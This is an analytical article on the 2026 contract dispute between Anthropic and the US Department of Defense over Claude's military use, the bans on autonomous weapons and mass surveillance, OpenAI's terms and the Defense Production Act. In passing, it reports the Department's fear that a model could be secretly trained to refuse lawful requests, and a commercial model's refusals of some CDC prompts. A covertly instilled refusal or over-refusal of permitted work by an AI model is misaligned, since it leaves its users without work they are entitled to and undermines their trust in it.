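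Michael returned to the subject in a sworn declaration for Anthropic's lawsuit. In summarizing it, the district court mentioned only a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a vendor of "operational support software". The court did not name the vendor or the operation, but Michael's podcast account and the Axios report suggest that they were probably Palantir and the operation in Venezuela. The court found nothing in the administrative record to show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the work, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify any step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use. Both sides accepted that Amodei had told the Department, before it took action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to its tools being used in that situation.

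On 2 March 2026 Michael wrote a memorandum to justify designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In it he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology that was "clearly permitted" under the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". He probably meant the Venezuela operation. If so, the Department itself placed that use under Anthropic's contract with Palantir. Anthropic's agreement with CDAO was direct and involved no prime contractor.

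Michael's wording is also relevant to whether the military broke Anthropic's rules. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* compared the raid with Anthropic's general usage policy, which forbids facilitating violence and restricts "battlefield management applications". But the platform companies had agreed to a looser policy for defence work, so a conflict with the general policy would not prove a breach. The Department considered the use permitted, and Amodei did not object to it.

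### How the agreement got credit for other work

Reports on the raid often mentioned the prototype agreement. The Journal's report described Claude's deployment through Palantir and, in the next sentence, said officials were considering cancelling Anthropic's contract worth up to $200 million. Axios wrote that Anthropic had signed a contract of that value and immediately added that Claude was the first model the Pentagon had brought into its classified networks. These statements are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the contract had put Claude on those networks.

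In a notice to clients, the law firm Goodwin presented the CDAO award, an agreement to develop prototypes, as evidence of operational use. The notice said the Department had deployed Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and continued, "In fact, in July 2025", before describing the award.

Anthropic had encouraged a similar reading. In its August 2025 announcement of the GSA offer, it called Claude a trusted partner for "some of the government's most critical missions" and gave the month-old CDAO agreement as its first example. It mentioned Palantir later in the announcement, as one of several companies through which agencies could get Claude.

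Journalists probably also used the $200 million figure because its size conveyed what was at stake. GSA's offer cost an agency $1, and the news reports gave no price for Palantir's use of Claude.

There was also good reason to mention the contract, because the Department was considering cancelling it over a dispute that included Claude's use on Palantir's platforms. Cancellation would end Anthropic's direct work for CDAO but would not by itself remove Claude from those platforms. To do that, the Department would have to act through its prime contractors. In its appeal brief, Anthropic listed one ordinary way: negotiating a change to the prime contract that removes the subcontractor.

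## The terms in dispute when the talks stalled

When CDAO signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, the military was already using Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Two months later, the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, and by late January 2026 the talks had stalled.

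### What the two sides were negotiating

The US District Court for the Northern District of California traced the dispute to autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department demanded that it and its contractors and subcontractors be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dated the demand to September and told the appeals court that the Department had never made it before. GenAI.mil opened in December without Claude. The Department had chosen Google's Gemini for the platform, and in January Hegseth announced that the military would also use xAI's Grok, according to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*.

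News reports tied the talks more closely to the July agreement. Reuters described "extensive talks under a contract worth up to $200 million". In Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026), a person familiar with the negotiations said they concerned extending a contract. The Intercept, which had seen the contract papers, reported that the two sides fell out while negotiating amendments to the July agreement, when Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks.

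These accounts are consistent if the talks began with GenAI.mil and then widened. GenAI.mil was probably an unclassified platform at the time, because it ran Gemini, and in February the Department was still using Google's models only on unclassified systems. A deal for classified networks would therefore have gone beyond the original subject. The "extension" probably meant more work rather than more time, since Anthropic's agreement already ran until July 2027.

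The form of the new deal is less certain. OpenAI moved onto classified networks through an amendment to its prototype agreement, so the Department may have planned to amend Anthropic's as well. But Anthropic described the GenAI.mil contract as additional to the July agreement, and neither side has published the drafts.

The dispute was about the terms of future use, not Anthropic's work under the July agreement. Anthropic told the district court that, apart from the talks over restrictions, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. Both bans had been in the Department's terms from the start. Bloomberg's source described them as "additional protections" that Anthropic wanted to put on Claude, but they were additional only compared with the contract the Department now wanted.

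### What the terms meant

The district court described the two restrictions as bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare most naturally means letting Claude choose and attack people without a human deciding to kill them. Mass surveillance means monitoring large numbers of people rather than investigating particular suspects. The full definitions are in a government addendum that Anthropic has not published.

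Second-hand descriptions of the weapons restriction differ in ways that would matter in practice. Bloomberg's source said Anthropic wanted to stop the use of Claude to develop weapons that work without human involvement. Reuters' sources spoke of weapons targeting "without sufficient human oversight". An engineer who used Claude to write navigation software for an autonomous drone might break a ban on developing such weapons, even if Claude never took part in an attack. An officer who approved Claude's list of targets after a few seconds' thought would have kept a human involved, but perhaps without sufficient oversight. Anthropic summarized its policy broadly, as prohibiting the use of Claude "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare.

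Under the "any lawful use" term, the Department could use a model for anything the law did not forbid, and a supplier's usage policy could not narrow that permission. Axios reported that the Department wanted all four AI companies to accept this even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. The Associated Press described the demand as one for "unrestricted use" (O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*), but the Constitution, statutes and the law of war would still have applied. The Department's lawyers would normally decide first whether a use was lawful, and courts and Congress could disagree later if they learned of the use.

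### The exchange from September to January

Neither the court nor Anthropic's appeal brief lists the restrictions that Anthropic offered to drop. The policy for the Department's platform partners was already looser than the commercial one, so Anthropic had fewer restrictions left to drop.

On 4 December 2025 Michael, the Department's chief negotiator, met Anthropic's leaders. He and Amodei then emailed each other until March, arguing over the two restrictions and trading draft contract language. Amodei was ill that month, which slowed the talks, according to Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*.

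Hegseth issued his AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, before the correspondence resumed. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Michael had been asking Anthropic to accept this term, and the Secretary now required it of all AI suppliers. To accept Anthropic's restrictions after that, Michael would have needed either an exception or wording that satisfied both sides.

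On 14 January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei replied the next day and explained his proposed limits in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing how the Department conducted operations.

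The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that during the exchange Michael called the proposed limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also asked Amodei to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The district court found the private negotiations consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one. Both sides had explained their positions clearly by mid-January, and neither gave way on the two restrictions.

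### The Department's argument

The Department argues that an elected government decides how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier who forbids some lawful uses takes over part of that decision. In the Department's view, the armed forces cannot safely depend on a tool whose supplier has that power, so suppliers must accept every lawful use.

Michael argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses AI, according to a person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei publicly acknowledged in February that the government had authority over military decisions, but he held that Anthropic could decide what it was willing to sell. On this view, the Department could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, as it could with any supplier.

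That answer is convincing for a new purchase but less so for a model the military already relies on. Trump's order gave the Department six months to replace Claude, and a supplier could do real damage by withdrawing support at a bad moment during such a period. Amodei's offer of an orderly transition addressed much of this risk, though the Department would have had to trust him to honor it.

The appeal to elected government has another weakness, because "any lawful use" also covers practices that Congress has never considered, and the executive branch may adopt them in secret on the advice of its own lawyers. A defender of the Department could reply that Congress should then pass a law, and that a company's contract is a poor substitute for one.

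#### Whether Anthropic had a veto

Michael wrote in his memorandum justifying the supply-chain-risk designation that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" over the military. A veto requires some way to stop an action, but the district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy once it had delivered a model.

The Department could reply that contracts still matter even when nobody can enforce them automatically. Its lawyers might tell a commander not to use Claude for a banned purpose, and Anthropic might end its contract or refuse to supply the next model if it learned of a breach. These constraints are real and would affect the military's planning, but they would not let Anthropic halt an operation already under way.

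Anthropic had more influence before delivery, when it trained the model. Reuters' sources said Claude is trained to avoid steps that might cause harm, and that Anthropic's own staff would adapt it for the Pentagon. Unlike a usage policy, which sets rules for users, training affects how the model responds to their requests. The Department argued in court that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future model.

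Changing the contract would not remove that risk, because a company could accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refused certain requests or handled them badly. The Department's own tests of each new version offered some protection. The Department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

Anthropic's inability to enforce the policy also weakens its side of the argument, because the two restrictions could prevent misuse only if officials followed them or someone reported a breach.

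#### The disputed telephone call

In a declaration of 24 March 2026, Michael complained more specifically that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported an exchange in early December, probably the same one. In its account, Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and a Claude model that could help stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged him.

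Anthropic denied asking for an approval role in the Department's "operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions. The court understood Michael's account to mean that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its policy, but it did not decide exactly what Anthropic's leaders had said at the meeting.

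Both accounts could be partly right. If a contract bans a use but lets the supplier approve exceptions, the customer has to ask the supplier for each one. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, and Michael as a requirement to get a company's permission in the middle of an attack. A phone call would be an unworkable safeguard when there are only minutes to respond to a missile.

The example is a poor test of the restriction, though, because shooting down an unmanned missile need not kill anyone and so may not count as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael rejected drawing this kind of line, writing that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". He had a point, since an interceptor that can destroy a missile may also be able to destroy an aircraft with people in it. But the two sides could have agreed in advance on exceptions for named missions,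 so that no call was needed.

Michael's account also needs some caution because he wrote the declaration to defend the designation in court. The Next Web reported that his financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

#### Whether the restrictions had got in the way

Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. This is weak evidence, given how little Anthropic could see. The Department was in a better position to produce an example. Its lawyers repeatedly cited the commercial model's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those refusals show that a model poorly suited to official work can interfere with it, but they had nothing to do with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

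The Department's strongest argument was therefore that it might find out during a war that a contract restricted something it needed to do. That was a reasonable thing to want to avoid. The argument would be stronger if Claude were the only suitable model, but by Hegseth's own account, none of the Department's many other suppliers had raised the concerns Anthropic did.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic justified each restriction separately, arguing that Claude was too unreliable to fight without human control and that existing law did not protect Americans from AI-assisted surveillance.

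#### Autonomous warfare

In lethal warfare, the mistakes language models are prone to may kill civilians or American troops. A human who reviews the model's recommendation might catch the error. Anthropic argued that it understood Claude's weaknesses better than its customers did and should not supply the model for a task it considered unsafe.

One objection is that the Department tests the models itself. Its evaluators give each new version prompts based on real tasks and compare the responses with those of people and earlier models. They could also test the models on classified weapons and battlefield data that Anthropic would never see. On this view, the developer should report what it knows about the risks and let the military decide whether a system is ready.

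Tests can miss rare failures, especially when an enemy is trying to confuse the system. Anthropic could refuse to support a use it considered dangerous even if the Department was willing to accept the risk. But the district court's account of the emails gives no error rates for the disputed uses, and without them outsiders cannot judge how unreliable Claude would have been in a particular weapon. The case for caution was based on how language models generally behave and how severe the possible harm was.

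Anthropic told the court that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond Claude's "current ability". This objection about reliability applied only to the models of the time, so a much better model might one day justify lifting the ban. Anthropic also objected on grounds that better technology would not change, saying that separating Claude from its essential limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Department could test the claim about reliability but could not resolve this second objection that way.

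#### Mass surveillance

Anthropic's other argument was that AI reduced the work surveillance required. An agency might have lawfully held records on millions of people, but it did not have enough analysts to study them all. AI could read the records, connect them and produce a profile of each person at little cost. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

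He also raised the possibility of accidental surveillance, which a rule against deliberate surveillance would not prevent. An analyst might ask Claude to investigate a foreign organisation, and Claude might search the records of Americans distantly connected to it. In Anthropic's view, the model could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

The Department's supporters could answer that Congress should fix outdated laws and that an AI company has no authority to do it by contract. That is a good objection to a private company writing surveillance policy for the whole country, but it is weaker when the company is only declining to supply its own product. Congress might take years to act, and in the meantime Anthropic would be helping with the surveillance it wanted Congress to restrict.

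OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use its models for it. If so, Anthropic's ban would have restricted the Department very little. But Amodei pointed out to Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance, and "mass surveillance" has no single legal definition. Officials might consider an activity lawful and deny that it was mass surveillance.

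The Department had some reason to resist a ban even on something it did not intend to do. An intelligence database about foreigners may also contain information about Americans, and officials might avoid legitimate work if they could not tell what Anthropic's ban covered. A precise definition would have reduced that problem but would not have satisfied officials who objected in principle to a supplier setting the limits.

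### The test of purchased data

The difference between the two sides' terms is clearest for commercial data about Americans. The government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. Data brokers sell similar records, often collected through mobile apps, and government agencies have bought them without a warrant, reasoning that a purchase is not a search. The data may not include names, but a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday can often be linked to its owner.

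Suppose a military intelligence office buys a year of location records for five million phones in the United States. It asks Claude to identify the phones' owners and their friends, and to flag anyone who has attended certain political meetings. Government lawyers conclude that the office acquired the data legally and has a valid security purpose.

Under the "any lawful use" term alone, the office could go ahead because the lawyers had found the project lawful. Anthropic could argue that they were wrong about the law, but it could not object that the project was unacceptable even though it was lawful. The term would not have permitted the project if the lawyers had concluded that it violated the Constitution because of the political meetings.

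Anthropic's ban would very probably rule out the project, which would monitor millions of Americans without individual suspicion. Other uses of the same data would be harder to classify, such as searching the records for one phone belonging to a known foreign spy, or counting the vehicles near a base without identifying their drivers. Without the full text of the policy, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure which uses Anthropic would have prohibited.

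In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had asked the company to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", and he called the request "very suspicious", according to *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, a RoboRhythms blog post that sides with him. If this account is accurate, Anthropic had tried to cover such analysis explicitly and the Pentagon had objected.

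The request to delete the phrase suggests that the disagreement had practical consequences, because the phrase concerned something the government could plausibly do within the law. It does not prove that the Pentagon planned to do it. Officials who opposed every supplier restriction would have wanted to delete the phrase anyway, and an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by TechYes said the Pentagon "has not asked us to support that type of collection or analysis".

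### The terms OpenAI accepted

On 27 February 2026, the day the Department's deadline for Anthropic ran out, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. It published part of its contract the next day and wrote that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but added conditions, some of which it expanded on 2 March.

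| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | 27 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed laws and directives. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
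| Other high-stakes decisions | Not one of the two restrictions | The model may not make decisions that the same authorities reserve for a human |
| Supplier's means of checking | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and has cleared staff involved |

The weapons clause is much narrower than Anthropic's ban. It applies only where an existing rule requires human control, so it adds a contractual remedy but no new limit. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment. That directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons outright.

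OpenAI relied on technical limits to fill the gap. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only agreement did not allow. That limit would rule out a drone that had to operate without a connection, but it might not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to a connected drone. OpenAI also said that its own software could detect violations.

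The February wording left a large gap on purchased data. A project with a written purpose and an approval process might not count as "unconstrained", and the clause referred to the same laws that Anthropic considered inadequate. OpenAI's spokesperson nevertheless said the clause barred analysis of Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". That interpretation would rule out the five-million-phone project, but the published words do not clearly require it.

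The March addition prohibited deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal information. On a natural reading, this barred the intelligence office from using OpenAI's model for its project. OpenAI had thus obtained, at least on paper, a limit close to the one Anthropic wanted. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service.

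Former defence officials doubted how much this wording would achieve. One who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". The Department could collect information on Americans while looking for foreigners and say it had not meant to monitor them. Amodei had warned Michael about similar accidental surveillance.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary and general counsel of the Army, said he was "not confident in the language at all". He did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, because that would keep OpenAI's tools out of important work such as analysing intelligence on the war with Iran. Carson was not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the full contract could show whether the exclusion existed.

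OpenAI said the contract tied the Department to current laws and policies even if they later changed, but the published excerpts leave this unclear. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 but refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates, and a lawyer could read those phrases as meaning the rules in force at the time of use. On that reading, Hegseth could loosen some of the limits by changing policy. Another part of the contract may prevent this, but OpenAI has not published the whole document.

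OpenAI also said it could terminate the agreement if the Department broke the terms. A standard clause in ordinary federal procurement contracts usually requires the company to keep working during a dispute. Prototype agreements need not contain that clause, so whether OpenAI could leave would depend on the terms it negotiated.

The contract papers obtained by The Intercept include a version of OpenAI's agreement that called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The corresponding text in the 27 February amendment is redacted, as is the amendment's whole section on "System Oversight".

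On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the March wording. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but he did not say whether it contained the March text word for word.

OpenAI asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company and said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach such a deal. In his leaked memo, written before the March addition, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported safeguards as "safety theater". Still, OpenAI's contract shows that Hegseth's January memorandum left some room for negotiation, since the Department could insist on "all lawful purposes" and also accept further conditions. The Department kept exchanging drafts with Anthropic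 until 4 March.

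## The reported risk of losing the contract

Reuters made the deadlock public on 29 January 2026, two weeks after Amodei had explained his proposed limits to Michael by email. At that point, nobody had publicly threatened to cancel Anthropic's agreement. Within a month, Hegseth had threatened either to end it and stop military contractors from working with the company, or to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

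### The Reuters report

Reuters' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* (2026) attributed its claims to varying numbers of unnamed people. Three said the two sides disagreed over safeguards against autonomous weapons targeting and domestic surveillance. Six said the talks had reached a standstill. "Some of the sources" described the concerns Anthropic's representatives had raised with officials, and some also said the Pentagon would probably need the company's cooperation to adapt Claude.

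Reuters wrote that the dispute "could threaten Anthropic's Pentagon business". It cited no source for this, so the warning was apparently its reporters' own judgment. No official in the story set a deadline or threatened to cancel anything. The warning concerned the Pentagon business as a whole, and Reuters mentioned the agreement worth up to $200 million only as the contract under which the talks had taken place.

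The reporters called the timing delicate. Anthropic was preparing for an eventual public offering, had spent "significant resources" courting national security customers, and wanted an active role in shaping government AI policy. It had previously clashed with the Trump administration. A company going public has to tell investors about its risks, and an open dispute with the government would be hard to leave out.

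The Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic said the government used its AI extensively for national security and that the two sides were having "productive discussions" about continuing the work. Both this account and the description of a standstill had some basis, since the two sides were deadlocked on the restrictions but still exchanging drafts.

### What later accounts added

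Some retellings presented the threat to the contract as more definite than Reuters did. Reuters had described talks "under" a contract, while The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) described negotiations "over" one and added that a $200 million contract "hangs in the balance". A reader could conclude that Anthropic was still trying to win the contract, which it had signed six months earlier.

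Parameter's *Pentagon and Anthropic battle over Claude AI military deployment terms* reported that, according to one source, the Pentagon might terminate the contract. The prediction proved correct, but Reuters had not reported it. Parameter mixed it with the Reuters story and did not identify the source or the outlet that had spoken to them.

eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026) followed Reuters almost word for word in places, then suggested without a source that AI firms might have to give up "lucrative government contracts". "Lucrative" hardly describes the $2 million committed to Anthropic.

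PC Gamer's *Anthropic's apparently starting to learn that it can't have its cake* claimed that Anthropic had turned to the military to help fund its models' development, though it acknowledged that the contract's ceiling was a fraction of what Microsoft and Nvidia had provided. It also speculated that Anthropic might want more money to remove the safeguards. Reuters reported neither idea, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned no disagreement over price in its account of the negotiations.

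### From a remark to an ultimatum

Hegseth had shown his displeasure before the Reuters story. On 12 January, when he announced that the military would use xAI's Grok, he criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with his thinking as saying he meant Anthropic. A Department official told Albergotti that the Department would deploy only models free from "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

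By then Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January had also given officials 180 days to put the "any lawful use" term into the Department's AI contracts, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. If the order covered existing agreements, Anthropic had until about 8 July to accept the term or risk losing its contract, which was due to expire a year later.

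The explicit threats began in mid-February. On the 15th, Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. A senior administration official said "everything's on the table", including a smaller partnership, but that the Department would need "an orderly replacement" if it dropped Anthropic. The official complained that the two restrictions left large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate over individual uses or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them.

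A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported that Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties and designating the company a supply-chain risk. The senior Pentagon official who spoke to Axios wanted to go further than cancelling the contract and "make sure they pay a price". The Department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, would say on the record only that it was reviewing the relationship. Another source said senior defence officials had welcomed the chance to pick a public fight, so they may have made some of the threats partly for public effect.

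Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He brought the deputy secretary, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, the Department's top lawyer, his spokesman and Michael, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A senior defence official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial.

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. According to the district court's summary of her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them.

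He nevertheless gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from partnering with the Department, its affiliates, or any other agency. Or the Department might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026) cites a person with direct knowledge of the meeting, who said Hegseth would terminate the $200 million contract by Friday unless Anthropic yielded. The district court did not list cancellation as a separate threat, but Anthropic could hardly have kept an agreement with a Department that refused to work with it.

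That same day, Reuters' *Anthropic digs in heels in dispute with Pentagon, source says* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had no intention of easing its restrictions. Talks were still continuing.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

If the Department had cancelled the July agreement, Anthropic would have lost the prototype work and the chance to earn more under the $200 million ceiling. A complete break with the Department would also have ended its hopes of a contract for GenAI.mil and of any production contract that followed a successful prototype.

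A designation could reach much further than the contract, to Anthropic customers that worked for the Pentagon. These included Palantir, which supplied Claude on classified networks, and companies that sold the military something unrelated to AI and used Claude elsewhere in their business. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) distinguished this threat from the cancellation of the existing contract and said the possible action could cripple Anthropic's business.

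| Threat | The July agreement | Other direct Pentagon business | Customers who work for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the relationship (15 February) | At stake | At stake | Probably Palantir's military platforms |
| Cut ties and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk (16 and 24 February) | At stake | At stake | At stake, perhaps including their non-military work |
| Use the Defense Production Act (24 February) | Anthropic would have to keep supplying Claude | Same | No direct threat |

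How many customers Anthropic would lose depended on how widely the Department applied a designation. Axios reported that contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own workflows. It also noted that, by Anthropic's count, eight of the ten biggest US companies were customers. Under that requirement, a contractor that builds aircraft might have to stop its accountants from using Claude.

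After the designation arrived, Amodei argued that it covered only the use of Claude "as a direct part of" contracts with the Department. On that reading, the manufacturer's accountants could keep using Claude, but Palantir would have to remove it from its military work. In February, however, Anthropic's customers could not know how broad a designation Hegseth would choose, and a cautious contractor might have looked for another model before finding out.

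The July agreement was the smallest of these losses. Its $200 million ceiling was a small fraction of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Axios reported, so the threat to cancel it put little financial pressure on Anthropic. That may be why Hegseth also threatened the company's other customers.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the Act's main powers to compel.

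One of those powers lets the government put its order ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. But priority would not have helped Hegseth, because the Department already had Claude and wanted different terms.

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act to redirect medical supplies. The government has rarely used the allocation power otherwise, so courts have had few chances to rule on its limits.

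Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but under a different title and only to make companies report on matters such as their training and safety tests. That precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all, but it did not establish that the government could dictate what a company's model would do.

#### Dropping the contract terms or retraining Claude

According to Rozenshtein, the legal answer depended on what the government demanded. It might order Anthropic to drop the two restrictions from the contract without changing the model. Government lawyers could argue that this was the same Claude on different terms, and that the Act allowed the president to set those terms. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy was part of the service, and that it did not offer Claude to anyone without one. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order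 for something it does not supply.

Rozenshtein considered the question open but thought the breadth of the Act's wording arguably favoured the government.

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, since a model with different behaviour looks more like a new product. A senior defence official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards", which could mean retraining. Government lawyers could point out that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, had argued that if Congress meant to make companies supply products they did not ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly.

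The nearest precedent was the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI had relied on a more general statute that did not expressly authorise such orders, so the government would have had a better case against Anthropic. Anthropic could also have argued that training a model is a form of expression, so an order to retrain Claude would violate its right to free speech. The courts have not settled that question.

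Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that to use Title I, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The scarcity requirement fits aluminium better than software, because a company can copy software without running out, though the computers that run an AI model may be in short supply.

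In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, Hegseth's threat would have required a declared emergency.

Anthropic could not safely have ignored an order while it argued these points, because the Act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected the company to comply under protest and ask a court for an immediate, temporary block. He also thought the threat alone could work if Anthropic believed it.

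Even if the courts had allowed the Department to compel Anthropic to adapt Claude, the Department would have had to rely on the staff of an unwilling company to do the work. The Department later told the court that it could not trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models.

#### Dangerous and indispensable

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because a designation would treat Anthropic as a security risk while an order under the Act would treat Claude as essential to national security. Rozenshtein raised the same objection, and the district court later counted the proposed order as evidence that the Department did not really fear sabotage.

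A supplier can be both useful and risky, because heavy reliance on its product increases the harm if it withdraws that product. Michael had worried about the military's reliance on Anthropic since the Venezuela operation. Hegseth had also presented the two measures as alternatives, so he did not have to defend using both at once.

But the remedy for relying too much on one company is to find another supplier. The designation instead concerned the risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert military systems. If Hegseth had believed Anthropic might do this, ordering the company to provide more of its software would have been reckless.

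### How replaceable Claude was

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model the military was using on its classified systems. The senior administration official who threatened a break with Anthropic told Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because competitors' models "are just behind" for specialised government work. Shortly before the meeting with Amodei, a defence official told Axios, "we need them and we need them now". Both spoke anonymously, but they were threatening or criticising Anthropic, so they had little reason to exaggerate its importance.

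Hegseth's remark that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns was about the terms other companies would accept, while the two officials were talking about what those companies' models could do. A company might allow every lawful use and still have no suitable model on a classified network.

xAI had recently signed a contract to bring Grok into classified settings, but Axios reported that it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. One source considered Google's Gemini a possible replacement, if Google accepted the Department's terms. The same source said Claude was ahead in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations. OpenAI told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement, as reported in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

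Agreeing to "all lawful use" for unclassified work also didn't mean these companies would accept it on classified networks. A source told Axios that the term hardly mattered when people were using AI to make slides. Some executives at OpenAI and Google shared Amodei's concerns about military uses, and both companies had reason to fear protests from their engineers, such as those Google faced in 2018. A senior official was confident that all three competitors would agree, but a source familiar with the talks told Axios that much remained undecided.

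Anthropic therefore had bargaining power, but only until a competitor was ready. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February weakened its position considerably, though replacing Claude still took months. In late March, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. Some federal officials still wanted Anthropic's AI for combat and cyber defence. They believed the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for national defence, and credited Anthropic with much of that lead.

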